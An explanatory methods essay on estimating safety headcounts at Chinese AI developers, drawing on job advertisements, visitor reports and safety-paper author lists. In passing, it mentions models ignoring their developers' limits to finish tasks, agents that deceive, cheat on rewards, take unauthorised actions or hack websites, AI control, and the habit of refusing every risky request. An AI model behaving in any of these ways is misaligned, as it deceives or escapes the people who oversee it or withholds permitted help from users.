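# Estimating how many people Chinese AI developers devote to safety

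## What a safety headcount counts, and where the staff sit

A safety headcount is the number of people at an AI developer who work mainly on the safety of its models, under a stated rule for who counts. Outsiders use it as a rough sign of how much effort a company puts into safety compared with making its models more capable. Chinese developers rarely publish the number, so outsiders usually have to infer it.

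Voluntary disclosure fills little of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI developers, uses public material and a voluntary survey of the companies. Nine of the survey's questions, printed in the full *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, concern safety practices, frameworks and teams. If a company leaves them blank, the graders have to rely on public papers, policies and news articles. Job advertisements are another source. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* uses them because a company has to describe the work to attract the right applicants.

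Epoch AI covered six companies. Four are start-ups whose main business is building models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax. The other two, ByteDance and Alibaba, are large groups that build models in one unit among many. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, builds them in Seed, the department that oversees its AI research and language models, according to Jiang in *ByteDance unleashes open-source model to challenge AI systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud*. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing group, builds the Qwen models. Tencent and Baidu are also large groups with model units. A large group already has lawyers, security engineers and content reviewers who serve all its products, and some of them work on AI. This makes it harder to find its safety staff, and to decide who counts as safety staff, than at a start-up.

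### Three counts

A safety headcount depends first on whose work qualifies. A narrow count includes only people who do alignment research or who assess and reduce severe risks from the developer's own models. Alignment here means work to make a model act as its developers intend and within the limits they set. A middle count adds people who train refusals, build guardrails or test models for harmful output. A broad count adds content review, cybersecurity, data protection and compliance staff who work on AI products.

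Five invented jobs show whom each count includes. An alignment researcher runs experiments on why a model sometimes ignores its developers' limits to finish a task, and looks for training methods that prevent it. A chemical and biological risk evaluator measures how much an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon. Both belong in the narrow, middle and broad counts. A refusal-training engineer, who writes examples in which the model declines forbidden requests and trains the model on them, belongs in the middle and broad counts. A content reviewer reads chatbot answers that a filter has flagged and removes those that break the rules, while a data-security engineer controls who can open the stored chat logs. These two belong only in the broad count. A company with one person in each job would therefore have a safety headcount of two by the narrow count, three by the middle count and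 five by the broad count.

Real jobs are harder to sort. *Oyster-I* (2025), from a group at Alibaba that signs itself AAIG, is about what it calls constructive safety alignment, and it criticises the habit of answering every risky request with a refusal. The title contains the word alignment, but the subject is how a chatbot should handle delicate questions, which is close to the refusal engineer's job. One workable rule puts people who develop new methods in the narrow count and people who apply known methods to the next product in the middle count. That rule puts the *Oyster-I* team in the narrow count. Someone else could reasonably put them in the middle count, and the two estimates would then have different totals even if they agreed on all the facts.

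Job titles and team names are also weak guides. A ByteDance advertisement, preserved in a copy on the job board Outscal (*Model Safety Analyst*), describes a job following AI safety research and designing safety evaluations for models. That work belongs at least in the middle count, and in the narrow count if the evaluations cover severe risks such as weapons. The job is in Seed's Global Data team, so a count of people in teams with "safety" in the name would miss it.

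### What *anquan* covers

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It covers protecting a network from intruders as well as keeping a model from helping someone build a bomb.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, deals with the problem by printing both English words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The original comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. By Ding's summary, it covers lapses in value alignment (价值对齐失效), a standard list of security vulnerabilities in language-model software, and a news platform's blocking of more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content. These topics span the work of alignment researchers, cybersecurity engineers and content reviewers.

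Other translators choose "safety" or "security" case by case, though both normally translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*. The newsletter AI Safety in China, for example, translates the 2026 priorities of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and lists "AI security capability maturity assessment" near "Agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails". A reader who uses English translations to sort jobs into safety and security may therefore be relying on a distinction that the translator introduced.

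People tend to use *anquan* in its broad sense. Paul Triolo attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues, he says that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control over AI or its use in weapons and cyberattacks, though he thought this was starting to change. Graylin, who also attended, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

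The ambiguity leads to both overcounting and undercounting in searches of job advertisements or staff profiles. A search for 安全 returns firewall engineers and privacy specialists as well as model testers, and some of the engineers protect payment systems or office networks and belong in none of the three counts. It also misses alignment jobs whose descriptions don't use the word. More specific terms help, but each has its own complications.

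| Chinese term | English | Usual work | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Alignment | Training a model to follow intentions and limits | Narrow or middle |
| 内容安全 (*neirong anquan*) | Content safety | Filtering or reviewing output that breaks the law or platform rules | Middle for those who build or test a model's guardrails, broad for reviewers |
| 风控 (*fengkong*), short for 风险控制 | Risk control | Catching fraud, fake accounts and abuse of a service | Broad if the service is an AI product, otherwise none |
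| 红队测试 (*hongdui ceshi*) | Red teaming | Attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses | Narrow or middle if the target is a model, broad if it is an AI product's network |

*字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a Lianhe Zaobao newspaper article on ByteDance, defines 对齐 (alignment) as keeping a model's behaviour consistent with human intentions and safety constraints. But Chinese office workers also use the word for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, and engineers use it for matching images to text. A keyword search can therefore find candidates for the count, but someone has to read the job descriptions to decide which ones to include.

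### Safety staff outside the model team

A headcount could read every job title correctly and still fail if it covered the wrong department, and Chinese model teams have mostly left safety to compliance units that serve the whole company. The most direct statement of this is in Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore daily, which reported in mid-October 2026 that Chinese model teams had in the past mostly placed safety and alignment within the company's overall safety compliance system (企业整体安全合规体系). UDN, a Taiwanese outlet, carried almost the same sentence in *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* and credited its account to The Paper, a news site in Shanghai. The two articles probably go back to one text, so they should count as one source. The sentence also served as background to a claim that flatters Seed, that it was the first leading Chinese lab to set up a separate safety department.

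Accounts from people who visited the labs in 2026 offer a partial check. Graylin and colleagues report that in July, Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and seldom as a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's requirements and already found them burdensome. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China the same month, describes a meeting at a large technology company in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The company's general counsel and its heads of AI security, marketing and communications attended, and they insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological ones. Their attendance is consistent with lawyers and a security department handling safety at the company, but doesn't prove that they do. Firms often send senior managers to meet foreigners, and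 the "security" in "head of AI security" may just be a translation of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.

Regulation gives companies a reason to organise the work this way. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, deals with AI companies weekly and sometimes daily, and reviews each service before the public can use it. The rules apply mainly to the service and less to the underlying model. Labenz saw the effect in Chinese chatbot apps, where answers to sensitive questions began to appear and then vanished, apparently because a separate monitor had cut the model off. The engineers who build such monitors belong in the middle count, and they could easily work in the product or compliance unit and have no part in training the model.

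Researchers on the model teams showed little interest in safety. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, toured most of the leading labs in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that many of his hosts saw their role as building the best model and considered debates about how models should behave outside their job. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and said that a start-up short of computing power had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence.

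These remarks deserve less weight than their number suggests. Both writers were on the same trip, so they heard many of the same people. Lingua Sinica cautions that the group met only a few staff at each company, all trying to make a good impression. A commenter on Lambert's article, who claimed to work at one of the labs, similarly said Lambert had missed the rivalry between labs because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor. The remarks also describe attitudes, not how many people work on safety. A researcher may show little interest in safety because a colleague in the compliance unit handles it.

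Some safety work, however, is done inside model teams. Before October 2026 the website of ByteDance Seed already listed "Responsible AI" among its teams, next to vision, speech and robotics, so ByteDance had some safety staff inside its model unit well before it gave them a department. At another company, a developer who trained AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) told the visitors that the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking websites. According to Lingua Sinica, that developer's team had built its own safety framework, borrowing from METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models. The people who did this work probably didn't have safety job titles.

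Labenz had the impression that established companies were more inclined than start-ups to do safety work, perhaps because they had more to lose and more money to spend. He also cites a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, which found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not with every model. These published results don't show how many people ran the tests or which departments they came from.

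An estimate based only on the model team's staff list can therefore miss much of the middle count and nearly all of the broad one. At Alibaba, for example, *Oyster-I* carries the name of AAIG, not Qwen, so a search limited to the Qwen team could overlook the people who worked on it. At a start-up, the more likely error is to see no safety team and conclude that nobody does safety work, when the people who train the agents do it for part of their week.

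### People, vacancies and working time

A headcount should cover people who work at the company on a given date, not vacancies. Seed was seeking ten researchers for its new department in October 2026, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Those ten were planned hires, so adding them to the current staff would overstate the headcount. Some vacancies are never filled, and others replace someone who has just left, which leaves the total unchanged.

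People who spend only part of their time on safety are also hard to count. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one. Suppose eight engineers on an agent team each spend a quarter of their time on safety. Together they supply two full-time equivalents, but they add nothing to the headcount under the rule that safety must be a person's main work. Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's full-time equivalents with another's headcount would be a mistake. The difference matters most at start-ups, where specialised roles are scarcer.

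Students also make staff harder to count. Interconnects reports that a large proportion of the core contributors at the Chinese labs were active students. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, adds in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that their internships last one or two years, and that the labs treat them as full-time employees with full access to data and computing power. Such an intern works as many hours as anyone else on the team but may be missing from the company's official staff total. Anyone making the estimate has to decide whether to count interns, and apply that decision to both the safety staff and the total they are compared with.

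### The share

A headcount of 30 would be large at a company of 200 people and tiny at a company of 100,000. To compare companies of different sizes, divide the safety headcount by a denominator, which is either the total staff or the total technical staff:

share = safety headcount ÷ denominator

A hypothetical company has 1,200 employees, of whom 800 are technical. Its narrow safety headcount is 8, its middle count is 30 and its broad count is 120.

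| Invented company | Share of all 1,200 staff | Share of 800 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count (8) | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Middle count (30) | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Broad count (120) | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Every cell refers to the same company, but the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. A critic could report that under one per cent of its staff work on safety, while its press office could report fifteen per cent.

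The 15 per cent figure is faulty because the broad count of 120 includes content reviewers and compliance officers, many of whom are not technical staff, while the total of 800 covers only technical staff. If 70 of the 120 are non-technical, the share should be 50 divided by 800, or 6.3 per cent. Interns can also distort the result. If the company also has 200 full-time interns on its technical teams, none of them in safety, counting them raises the technical total to 1,000 and lowers the middle share from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent.

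The estimate also depends on where the safety staff sit. If 18 of the 30 people in the middle count sit in the compliance unit, a researcher using the model team's staff list will find only 12 and report 1.0 per cent of total staff instead of 2.5. If the invented company is one unit of a group with 60,000 employees, the same 30 people make up 0.05 per cent of the group, a figure that mostly reflects how many people work in its other businesses. For Seed or Qwen, it makes more sense to divide by the number of people who work on AI, and to include compliance staff who work on AI in both the safety headcount and the denominator.

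## Estimating from job postings

Job postings are public and often list a role's duties, so counting the safety jobs a company is trying to fill is slow but mostly straightforward. Using postings to estimate how many people already do such work requires a formula and assumptions that outsiders can rarely check.

### Collecting the advertisements

An estimate from job postings can start with the open advertisements on each company's own careers site, in Chinese and English, all saved on the same day. Advertisements collected over several months will include vacancies that were never open at the same time. Copies on other job boards can cause the same error, because they may stay up after the original is taken down. ScoutJobs, for example, carried a copy of ByteDance's *Research Scientist* advertisement for the Seed Responsible AI team marked "Posted 9 hours ago", which may be the age of the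 copy rather than of the job.

Vacancies may also be spread over several pages. MiniMax, for example, has separate pages for graduates, interns and experienced hires. Skipping the graduate pages can leave out many jobs. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, an Epoch AI study (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), found that campus advertisements made up nearly 20 per cent of the open engineering roles at Chinese labs.

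Some of the jobs are outside China. ByteDance has advertised safety work in Singapore and San Jose, and Bloomberg's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026) reported that Seed had nearly 100 open roles in the US in February 2026. MiniMax had 16 postings in San Francisco in June 2026. The Chinese job pages may not list these jobs, and the English pages may not list those on the mainland, so a count from either alone may be too low.

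### Epoch AI's snapshot of June 2026

Wu and her co-authors published their study on 24 June 2026, using a snapshot dated 23 June of the six companies' careers sites. DeepSeek had only 47 of the 1,604 postings.

The researchers were trying to infer the companies' strategies. They concluded from the skills requested that Chinese labs still depended on Nvidia chips but were exploring domestic ones, and that start-ups were renting cloud computing and building data centres. Z.ai was mostly looking for people to sell to businesses, while Moonshot and MiniMax wanted marketing staff. The start-ups kept largely to language models and products built on them, while ByteDance and Alibaba were also hiring for robots and wearable devices. Of the postings that named a location, 93 per cent listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63 per cent listed Beijing.

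The study also compared how much experience employers wanted. Chinese labs required 1.6 years on average, against 5.5 at American labs. The size of the gap depends on how one treats advertisements that don't mention experience. According to one of the study's notes, they were counted as requiring zero years, but according to another, they were left out unless they were campus postings. If only advertisements with an explicit figure are counted, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years and the American one stays at 5.5. Chinese labs therefore seem to hire younger people, though the difference may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. This matters for a safety estimate because new graduates tend to arrive in yearly batches, which make the formula for converting vacancies into staff numbers less reliable.

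A table in the study's appendix shows which companies were hiring in eight areas: coding, roleplay, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, speech, and hardware. Safety wasn't one of the areas tabulated, so the table isn't evidence that safety jobs were absent. ByteDance had advertised several before the snapshot, including one for a red-teaming analyst in June 2025. Someone with the original 1,604 postings could add a safety row, but would have to read each job's duties.

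Wu and colleagues left Seed and Qwen out of their comparison of sales strategies because the parent companies might handle sales for them. The parent companies might also handle compliance and content safety, so anyone estimating safety staff from Seed's or Qwen's vacancies should also search the parent company's.

### How many jobs one posting stands for

DeepSeek's hiring in 2026 shows why the number of job postings may be far from the number of jobs. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 postings in March, several for work on agents. In June, DeepSeek said it would at least double every department's staff. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* lists 33 positions in seven categories: full-stack development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations and maintenance, product, model data strategy,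 deep learning research, and corporate functions.

Those 33 positions must have represented more than 33 hires. DeepSeek's headcount had passed 300 by the time it released its V4 model in 2026, according to a Chinese report that Global Times cites. Doubling that headcount would take at least 300 recruits, or about nine for each position on the list.

The September round was even more concentrated, with DeepSeek opening about 150 engineering posts and no research posts. Liu reports in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* that DeepSeek wanted people with two to ten years' experience and that the posts fell into two categories, backend development and elastic computing for agents. Someone counting advertisements might therefore have recorded two vacancies instead of about 150.

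The round included no research posts, so DeepSeek wasn't using it to recruit alignment researchers. That doesn't show how many it already had, or whether research vacancies from June were still open. DeepSeek also advertised other jobs in 2026 outside that round, including listings TechNode describes for people to plan, build and run data centres.

The timing of a snapshot matters too. AsiaOne and Global Times date the June announcement to 25 June, which would put it two days after Epoch AI's snapshot. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), an analysis from an Australian policy institute, gives 15 June. If 25 June is right, the 47 postings in Epoch AI's data may not reflect the whole expansion.

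### Removing duplicates

Once the advertisements are saved, the next step is to remove duplicates. The simplest case is a job open in more than one city. DeepSeek's *测试开发工程师(北京/杭州)* (2026), an advertisement for a software tester, names both Beijing and Hangzhou, but it is one posting and should count once. For its map of jobs, Epoch AI split each posting equally among its cities, so a job in two cities added half to each and the total stayed the same. Chinese and English versions of the same job should also count once. A shared job code shows that they match, and if there is no shared code, researchers have to compare the lists of duties.

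Similar text under different headings is harder to deal with. ByteDance once advertised for a scientist to work on Responsible AI in its ByteDance Research unit, and listed the same three duties, word for word, in an advertisement for a team working on "AI foundations". The pay was $224,000 to $410,000 a year in the Responsible AI version and $208,800 to $438,000 in the other. The difference in pay could reflect a different city, grade or date, or there could have been two jobs.

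ByteDance's site also has two pages that open with the same description of a senior safety job in Seed's Global Data team. One, *Senior Model Safety Analyst* (job code A251628), is for a post in Singapore. The other could be a duplicate or a second vacancy for the same work, so it is best to give a low figure that counts each distinct duty list once and a high figure that counts every page.

### Assigning each job to a count

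A job's duties determine whether it belongs in the narrow, middle or broad count. ByteDance's advertisements are useful examples because the jobs range from alignment research to routine testing. The table breaks down four of the advertisements.

The newest of the four ByteDance advertisements is for a researcher in Seed's Alignment & Preparedness team and lists five duties. Another, from ByteDance Research, is for a Responsible AI scientist and lists three. Outscal has copies of the other two, *Model Red-teaming Analyst* and an advertisement for a safety analyst. Both analysts work in Seed's Global Data team, which prepares training data.

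| Job | Duty, in brief | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment & Preparedness researcher | Train agents to avoid deception, cheating on their rewards and unauthorised actions | Narrow |
| | Assess dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and build safeguards | Narrow |
| | Automate attacks on models and train the models to resist them | Narrow if the methods are new, otherwise middle |
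| | Monitor models' actions, reasoning and internal workings | Narrow if the methods are new, otherwise middle |
| | Reproduce real failures, find the causes and put fixes into products | Middle |
| Responsible AI scientist | Develop advanced AI, particularly foundation models and agents | None |
| | Research ways to make AI more reliable, safe and trustworthy | Narrow or middle |
| | Contribute to products on AI safety and ethics | Middle |
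| Red-teaming analyst | Design and run attacks on models that handle text, images and other media | Middle |
| | Analyse the results and suggest ways to reduce harm | Middle |
| | Get the findings into training data, evaluations and releases | Middle |
| | Follow safety research and propose new stress tests | Middle, or narrow if the tests cover severe risks |
| Safety analyst | Follow safety research and propose new tests | Middle, or narrow if the tests cover severe risks |
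| | Design safety evaluations and ways to score them | Middle |
| | Analyse the results and advise on changes to the model | Middle |
| | Set up evaluation work with other teams | Middle |
| | Manage projects and allocate the team's resources | None by itself |

A person has only one main job, so the duties listed in an advertisement have to be reduced to a single classification. Advertisements don't give the time each duty takes, so a reasonable rule is to classify a job by its stated focus if it has one, and otherwise by where most of its duties fall. ByteDance describes its Alignment & Preparedness researcher job as having a "strong focus" on training agents to be safe by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so that job clearly belongs in the narrow count.

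The Responsible AI scientist is the hardest of the four to place. One of the three duties is ordinary AI development, and the other two are vague enough to cover almost anything labelled safety. ByteDance asked for experience with large-scale training, good programming and preferably success in coding competitions, but not for any background in safety. That doesn't rule out alignment research, but the middle count is the safer choice.

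Both analysts belong in the middle count. ByteDance warns applicants that they may see hate speech, self-harm, violence and material involving children, which suggests the tests deal mainly with harmful content. Neither advertisement mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks. The red-teaming analyst works with safety and policy teams, so ByteDance had other safety staff when it wrote the advertisement.

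A search limited to research jobs would miss this work. A copy of ByteDance's red-teaming advertisement, *Seed LLM Global Data* (2025), is dated 17 June 2025 and labelled "Operations". The careers site lists the senior analyst's team under the name "Global Operations".

Titles can be even less informative. ByteDance has used "LLM Training Operations Analyst" for at least two kinds of job in the data team. One advertisement is for safety-related projects and includes creating synthetic data. The introduction to another describes the job as mainly about code, but the first duty listed is to find and fix gaps in safety alignment, including through further training. The introduction may be left over from an older advertisement. Both jobs appear to belong in the middle count, but searching job titles for "safety" would miss them.

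ByteDance also advertises safety jobs outside Seed. Its *Research Scientist Graduate (Security-Flow)* (2026), posted in April, is for an "AI safety and security team" in Flow, another of the company's AI organisations. The team works on the security of language models and the products that use them. Like *anquan*, its name covers both safety and security, so its members could belong in the middle or the broad count.

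### Old jobs under new team names

When companies reorganise, they can advertise an old job under a new name. ByteDance listed the three duties of the Responsible AI scientist in an advertisement for ByteDance Research, and later in advertisements for a scientist in Seed Responsible AI and for a 2026 internship in that team. Someone who saw these advertisements separately might count three or four safety teams where there may have been one that moved.

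Keeping dated copies of job advertisements is the best way to avoid mistaking renamed work for new work. Each record should include the job code, title, team, city, full duty list, and the dates on which the advertisement was first and last seen. The Internet Archive and other job boards may have copies of pages that a company has since changed or removed. If a new team's advertisement has the same code or duties as an old one, it most likely describes existing work under a new name.

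The Alignment & Preparedness advertisement differs a lot from the older ones. It lists experience in areas such as AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to, and interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. But the new wording doesn't prove that the team consists of new people, because the Responsible AI researchers may have moved into it.

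The opposite mistake is to assume that teams with the same name are one team. In another 2026 internship advertisement, ByteDance describes its Responsible AI team as a technology centre that supports all the company's products. This may be a separate group from the one in Seed, as its duties are also different and include research on privacy and robustness as well as alignment. A further advertisement for work on Seed models mentions an "AI Data & Safety" department, but it is unclear how this relates to either group.

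### Looking at the other five companies

MiniMax has advertised for an "AI Security Researcher" in Beijing or Shanghai. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which lists jobs that its editors think do good, files it under AI safety and policy, but most of the duties concern making models better at cybersecurity, including finding vulnerabilities and breaking into systems to test them. This is capabilities work and belongs in none of the counts. One duty involves applying the findings to operational security, so the job could belong in the broad count if this means protecting MiniMax's own AI products. The board's description is an AI-written summary, so anyone making an estimate should check it against the original posting.

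The Strategist found a similar job at DeepSeek, whose code agent data engineers had a "Cybersecurity Special Project" among their duties. They were to write code that exploits software flaws, train agents to find such flaws, and design tests of how well the model did. A preparedness team might run very similar tests to decide on safeguards or hold back a release, but DeepSeek's engineers would use the results to improve the agent, so they don't count as safety staff.

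None of DeepSeek's seven job categories in June had safety in its name, but DeepSeek could place safety analysts under "model data strategy" or "deep learning research", much as ByteDance puts them in a data team. In March, DeepSeek's careers site listed an "Agent 数据评测专家", an expert in evaluating agents and their data. Only the list of duties would show whether that evaluation included safety.

The same goes for Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Web searches are a poor substitute for reading their careers sites, because search engines don't index every job page and many advertisements disappear quickly. Safety duties are most likely to appear in jobs in training data, evaluation and the later stages of model training, and in jobs with 安全 or 对齐 in the title.

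### From vacancies to staff

A company with four safety vacancies might have ten safety staff or fifty. Estimating staff from vacancies requires the team's hiring rate. If V positions are open on a given day and each stays open for an average of T years, the company hires V ÷ T people a year. For example, if T is a quarter of a year, the company fills its open positions four times a year and hires 4V people.

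Those recruits either enlarge the team or replace people who have left. Let H be the current safety headcount, g its yearly growth and a its yearly departures, both as fractions of H. The team then needs H × (g + a) recruits a year. Setting this equal to the number it hires gives:

V ÷ T = H × (g + a)

H = V ÷ (T × (g + a))

In an invented example, a company has four open safety positions (V = 4), and each stays open for three months (T = 0.25 years), so it hires 4 / 0.25 = 16 people a year. The estimate of its safety headcount then depends on how fast the team is growing and how often people leave.

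| Invented growth plus departures (g + a) | Estimated safety headcount (H) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 11 |

The same four advertisements could therefore come from a team of 11 people or one of 53. A small, fast-growing team can advertise as many jobs as a large, stable one, so we can't infer a large team from a long list of vacancies without some idea of how fast the team is growing.

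Growth is hard to estimate even for a whole company. The Strategist reports that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 people in February 2025 and had added only around 100 by July 2026, which gives a g of roughly 0.3. Global Times compares a core team of about 150 in early 2025 with a total of more than 300 in 2026, which gives about 0.5, though a core team isn't quite the same as a total headcount. If DeepSeek carried out its plan to double within a year, g would be about 0.7 rather than 1, because the formula measures growth against the staff at each moment, and that number rises during the year. A safety team may also grow faster or more slowly than the company as a whole.

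T is easier to measure, by visiting DeepSeek's careers site every week or two and recording when each advertisement appears and disappears. The publication dates on the advertisements (18 March 2026 for the software tester) give the age of each open job, but the average of those ages isn't T. If every job stayed open for exactly three months, the jobs open on any given day would be six weeks old on average, and using that figure as T would double the estimated headcount.

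Small vacancy counts add another source of error. If openings arise at random, a team that averages four vacancies will have between two and six on about 80% of days. With T at 0.25 and g + a at 0.8, the estimate on those days would range from 10 to 30 even if the team did not change. Averaging several snapshots reduces this error.

Companies also withdraw some advertisements without hiring anyone. If a quarter of the invented company's vacancies ended that way, it would hire 12 people a year and the estimate would fall from 20 to 15.

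The ByteDance advertisements described above can't simply be added up and put into the formula, because they date from June 2025 to autumn 2026 and V has to be the number open on one day. Each count also needs its own V. Four red-teaming vacancies can help estimate the middle count, but not the number of alignment researchers at the company.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a team already exists and recruits at a fairly steady rate, which isn't true of a new team. ByteDance Seed was seeking ten researchers for Alignment & Preparedness. With the same invented values of 0.25 and 0.8, the formula gives a staff of 50, whether the team had three people or thirty. Choosing a higher g doesn't solve the problem, because calculating a new team's growth rate requires knowing how many people it started with, which is what the formula was supposed to find.

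Some companies leave a job advertisement online indefinitely to collect applications, so T has no natural end. A standing advertisement like this may lead to no hires in a year or to a dozen. If one of the four invented vacancies is a standing advertisement that never leads to a hire, the true V is 3 and the estimate drops from 20 to 15. An advertisement whose text and job code haven't changed in more than a year may be a standing one, so it is worth calculating the estimate with and without it.

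Campus recruitment is seasonal. In April 2025 ByteDance began looking for about 30 new PhDs through its Top Seed programme, according to Huanqiu's *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*. It opened recruitment of 2027 graduates on 1 April 2026 (ByteDance Seed, 2026). If someone took a snapshot of postings in season and counted those 30 places as ordinary vacancies, each open for three months, they would estimate 120 hires a year instead of 30. A snapshot taken out of season might miss the places entirely. The Top Seed research topics that Huanqiu lists don't mention safety, but estimates for a safety team that recruits graduates this way would be distorted in the same way.

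One remedy is to leave campus places out of V and add the yearly campus intake, C, separately:

H = (V ÷ T + C) ÷ (g + a)

If the invented company also takes four graduates a year for safety work, it hires 20 people in total and the estimate becomes 25. Graduates can be included only if the company announces how many it wants for safety, or if someone can count them after they arrive.

This method misses people who transfer from other departments into safety posts that were never advertised. If the invented team gained 32 people a year and half of them transferred this way, the formula would count only the 16 hired through advertisements and give 20 staff instead of the true 40. The error is greatest when a company creates a safety department out of existing teams, because dozens of people can then change departments without any advertised vacancies.

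## Estimating from safety papers and contributor lists

Job advertisements miss people who move into safety jobs from other departments, but those people may have their names on a paper. Outsiders can collect names from safety papers, which print each author's affiliation (the employer or university the author gives). They can also check a model's technical report, in which the developer describes how it built and tested the model, because it may end with a list of contributors. Safety papers identify people who have done safety research, but only those who publish. A contributor list can name nearly everyone at a small company without showing who works on safety.

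### Choosing the papers

Counting authors requires a rule for which papers qualify. Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese safety papers going back to April 2023, and explained its rules in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It includes safety papers only if they study large models or AI models for scientific research, and only if Chinese authors contributed substantially. It excludes work on protecting model weights, data and buildings, but includes work on attacks that make a model misbehave and on the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons. Sorting papers by subject avoids the problem of translating *anquan*.

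The database doesn't correspond exactly to the narrow, middle or broad count. It covers alignment, attacks on models, tests for dangerous abilities, and what Concordia calls systemic safety, which includes watermarking and deepfake detection. ByteDance's Responsible AI team had published on unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge from a trained model, and watermarking, which hides a mark in text to show that a machine wrote it. Someone who develops unlearning methods fits the narrow count. Watermarking doesn't change what a model will do or test it for harmful output, so a watermarking specialist may belong only in the broad count, or in none of the three.

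Concordia, by contrast, undercounts interpretability papers. It found few from China, partly because researchers often study the internal workings of models too small to qualify. An estimate of the narrow count should therefore drop some of Concordia's papers and add papers from a separate search for interpretability.

### How many papers, and from whom

In the May 2024 edition, Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that. By the end of November 2025 the database held more than 700 papers, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. That averages about 22 a month over 32 months.

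On 14 July 2026, AI Safety in China announced a new edition of the report, written by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse and covering July 2025 to June 2026. The Cognitive Revolution puts the number of papers in Concordia's database at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. It calls this a more than tenfold increase from "a couple of papers a month in 2023", but Concordia's own figure for most of that year was six a month, which makes the increase eight- to tenfold.

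The number of safety staff may have grown much more slowly than that rate, because the same people can write more papers and students can join them. The total also covers papers from the whole country, and companies seem to write only a small share of them.

Concordia's list of key research groups is one sign of this. For the 2024 list, Concordia defined the last two or three names on each paper, usually the people who guided the research, as anchor authors. A group qualified if at least one member had been an anchor author on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities. The October 2023 list had 13, but its criteria were looser, so the drop doesn't mean that fewer groups were active.

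ByteDance's Responsible AI team was one of the few company groups on the list. Concordia left it off a chart of Chinese cities because researchers in the United States had done the work. Those researchers should be included in a count of ByteDance's safety staff only if the count is worldwide, not limited to China.

The list doesn't show how large these teams were, because one productive person is enough for a group to qualify. The anchor rule also suits universities, where the professor in charge is often listed last. If a company lists authors alphabetically, the last two or three names are just the ones latest in the alphabet.

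State-backed laboratories account for another part of the total. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, Shanghai AI Lab alone produced roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. It is also listed on four of the 12 technical papers in the spring 2026 issue of AI Safety in China. Three of the 12 list a company (China Mobile, Tencent and ByteDance), each time alongside a university or Shanghai AI Lab. The editors chose those papers and shortened some lists of institutions, so the sample could understate the companies' share. Even so, a national total is a poor guide to how many safety researchers the companies employ.

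### From fourteen names to two

Some safety papers have authors from several institutions, so counting every author as one company's employee would overstate that company's safety staff. *SafeSci*, a March 2026 paper on testing models in scientific subjects, has authors from Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and elsewhere. *The Missing Half*, a February paper on safety risks that arise during training, has authors from Tsinghua University and Tencent.

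A better method is to collect a year of qualifying papers, copy each author's affiliation from the paper, and remove the people who don't meet the rule for safety staff. The table shows an example using an invented paper from an invented company.

| Step | Authors left |
|---|---|
| List every name on the paper | 14 |
| Remove five who give only a university | 9 |
| Remove three whom a footnote identifies as interns | 6 |
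| Remove two with no other safety paper that year | 4 |
| Remove one whose "second paper" is by someone else with the same name | 3 |
| Remove a vice-president who signs papers on many subjects | 2 |

Some of these steps depend on earlier choices. If the estimate counts full-time interns as staff, the three interns should stay in and be subject to the same two-paper test as everyone else. Footnotes about internships are optional, so a student may look like an ordinary employee. A personal web page or an earlier paper can reveal the internship, particularly if the person lists both a company and a university.

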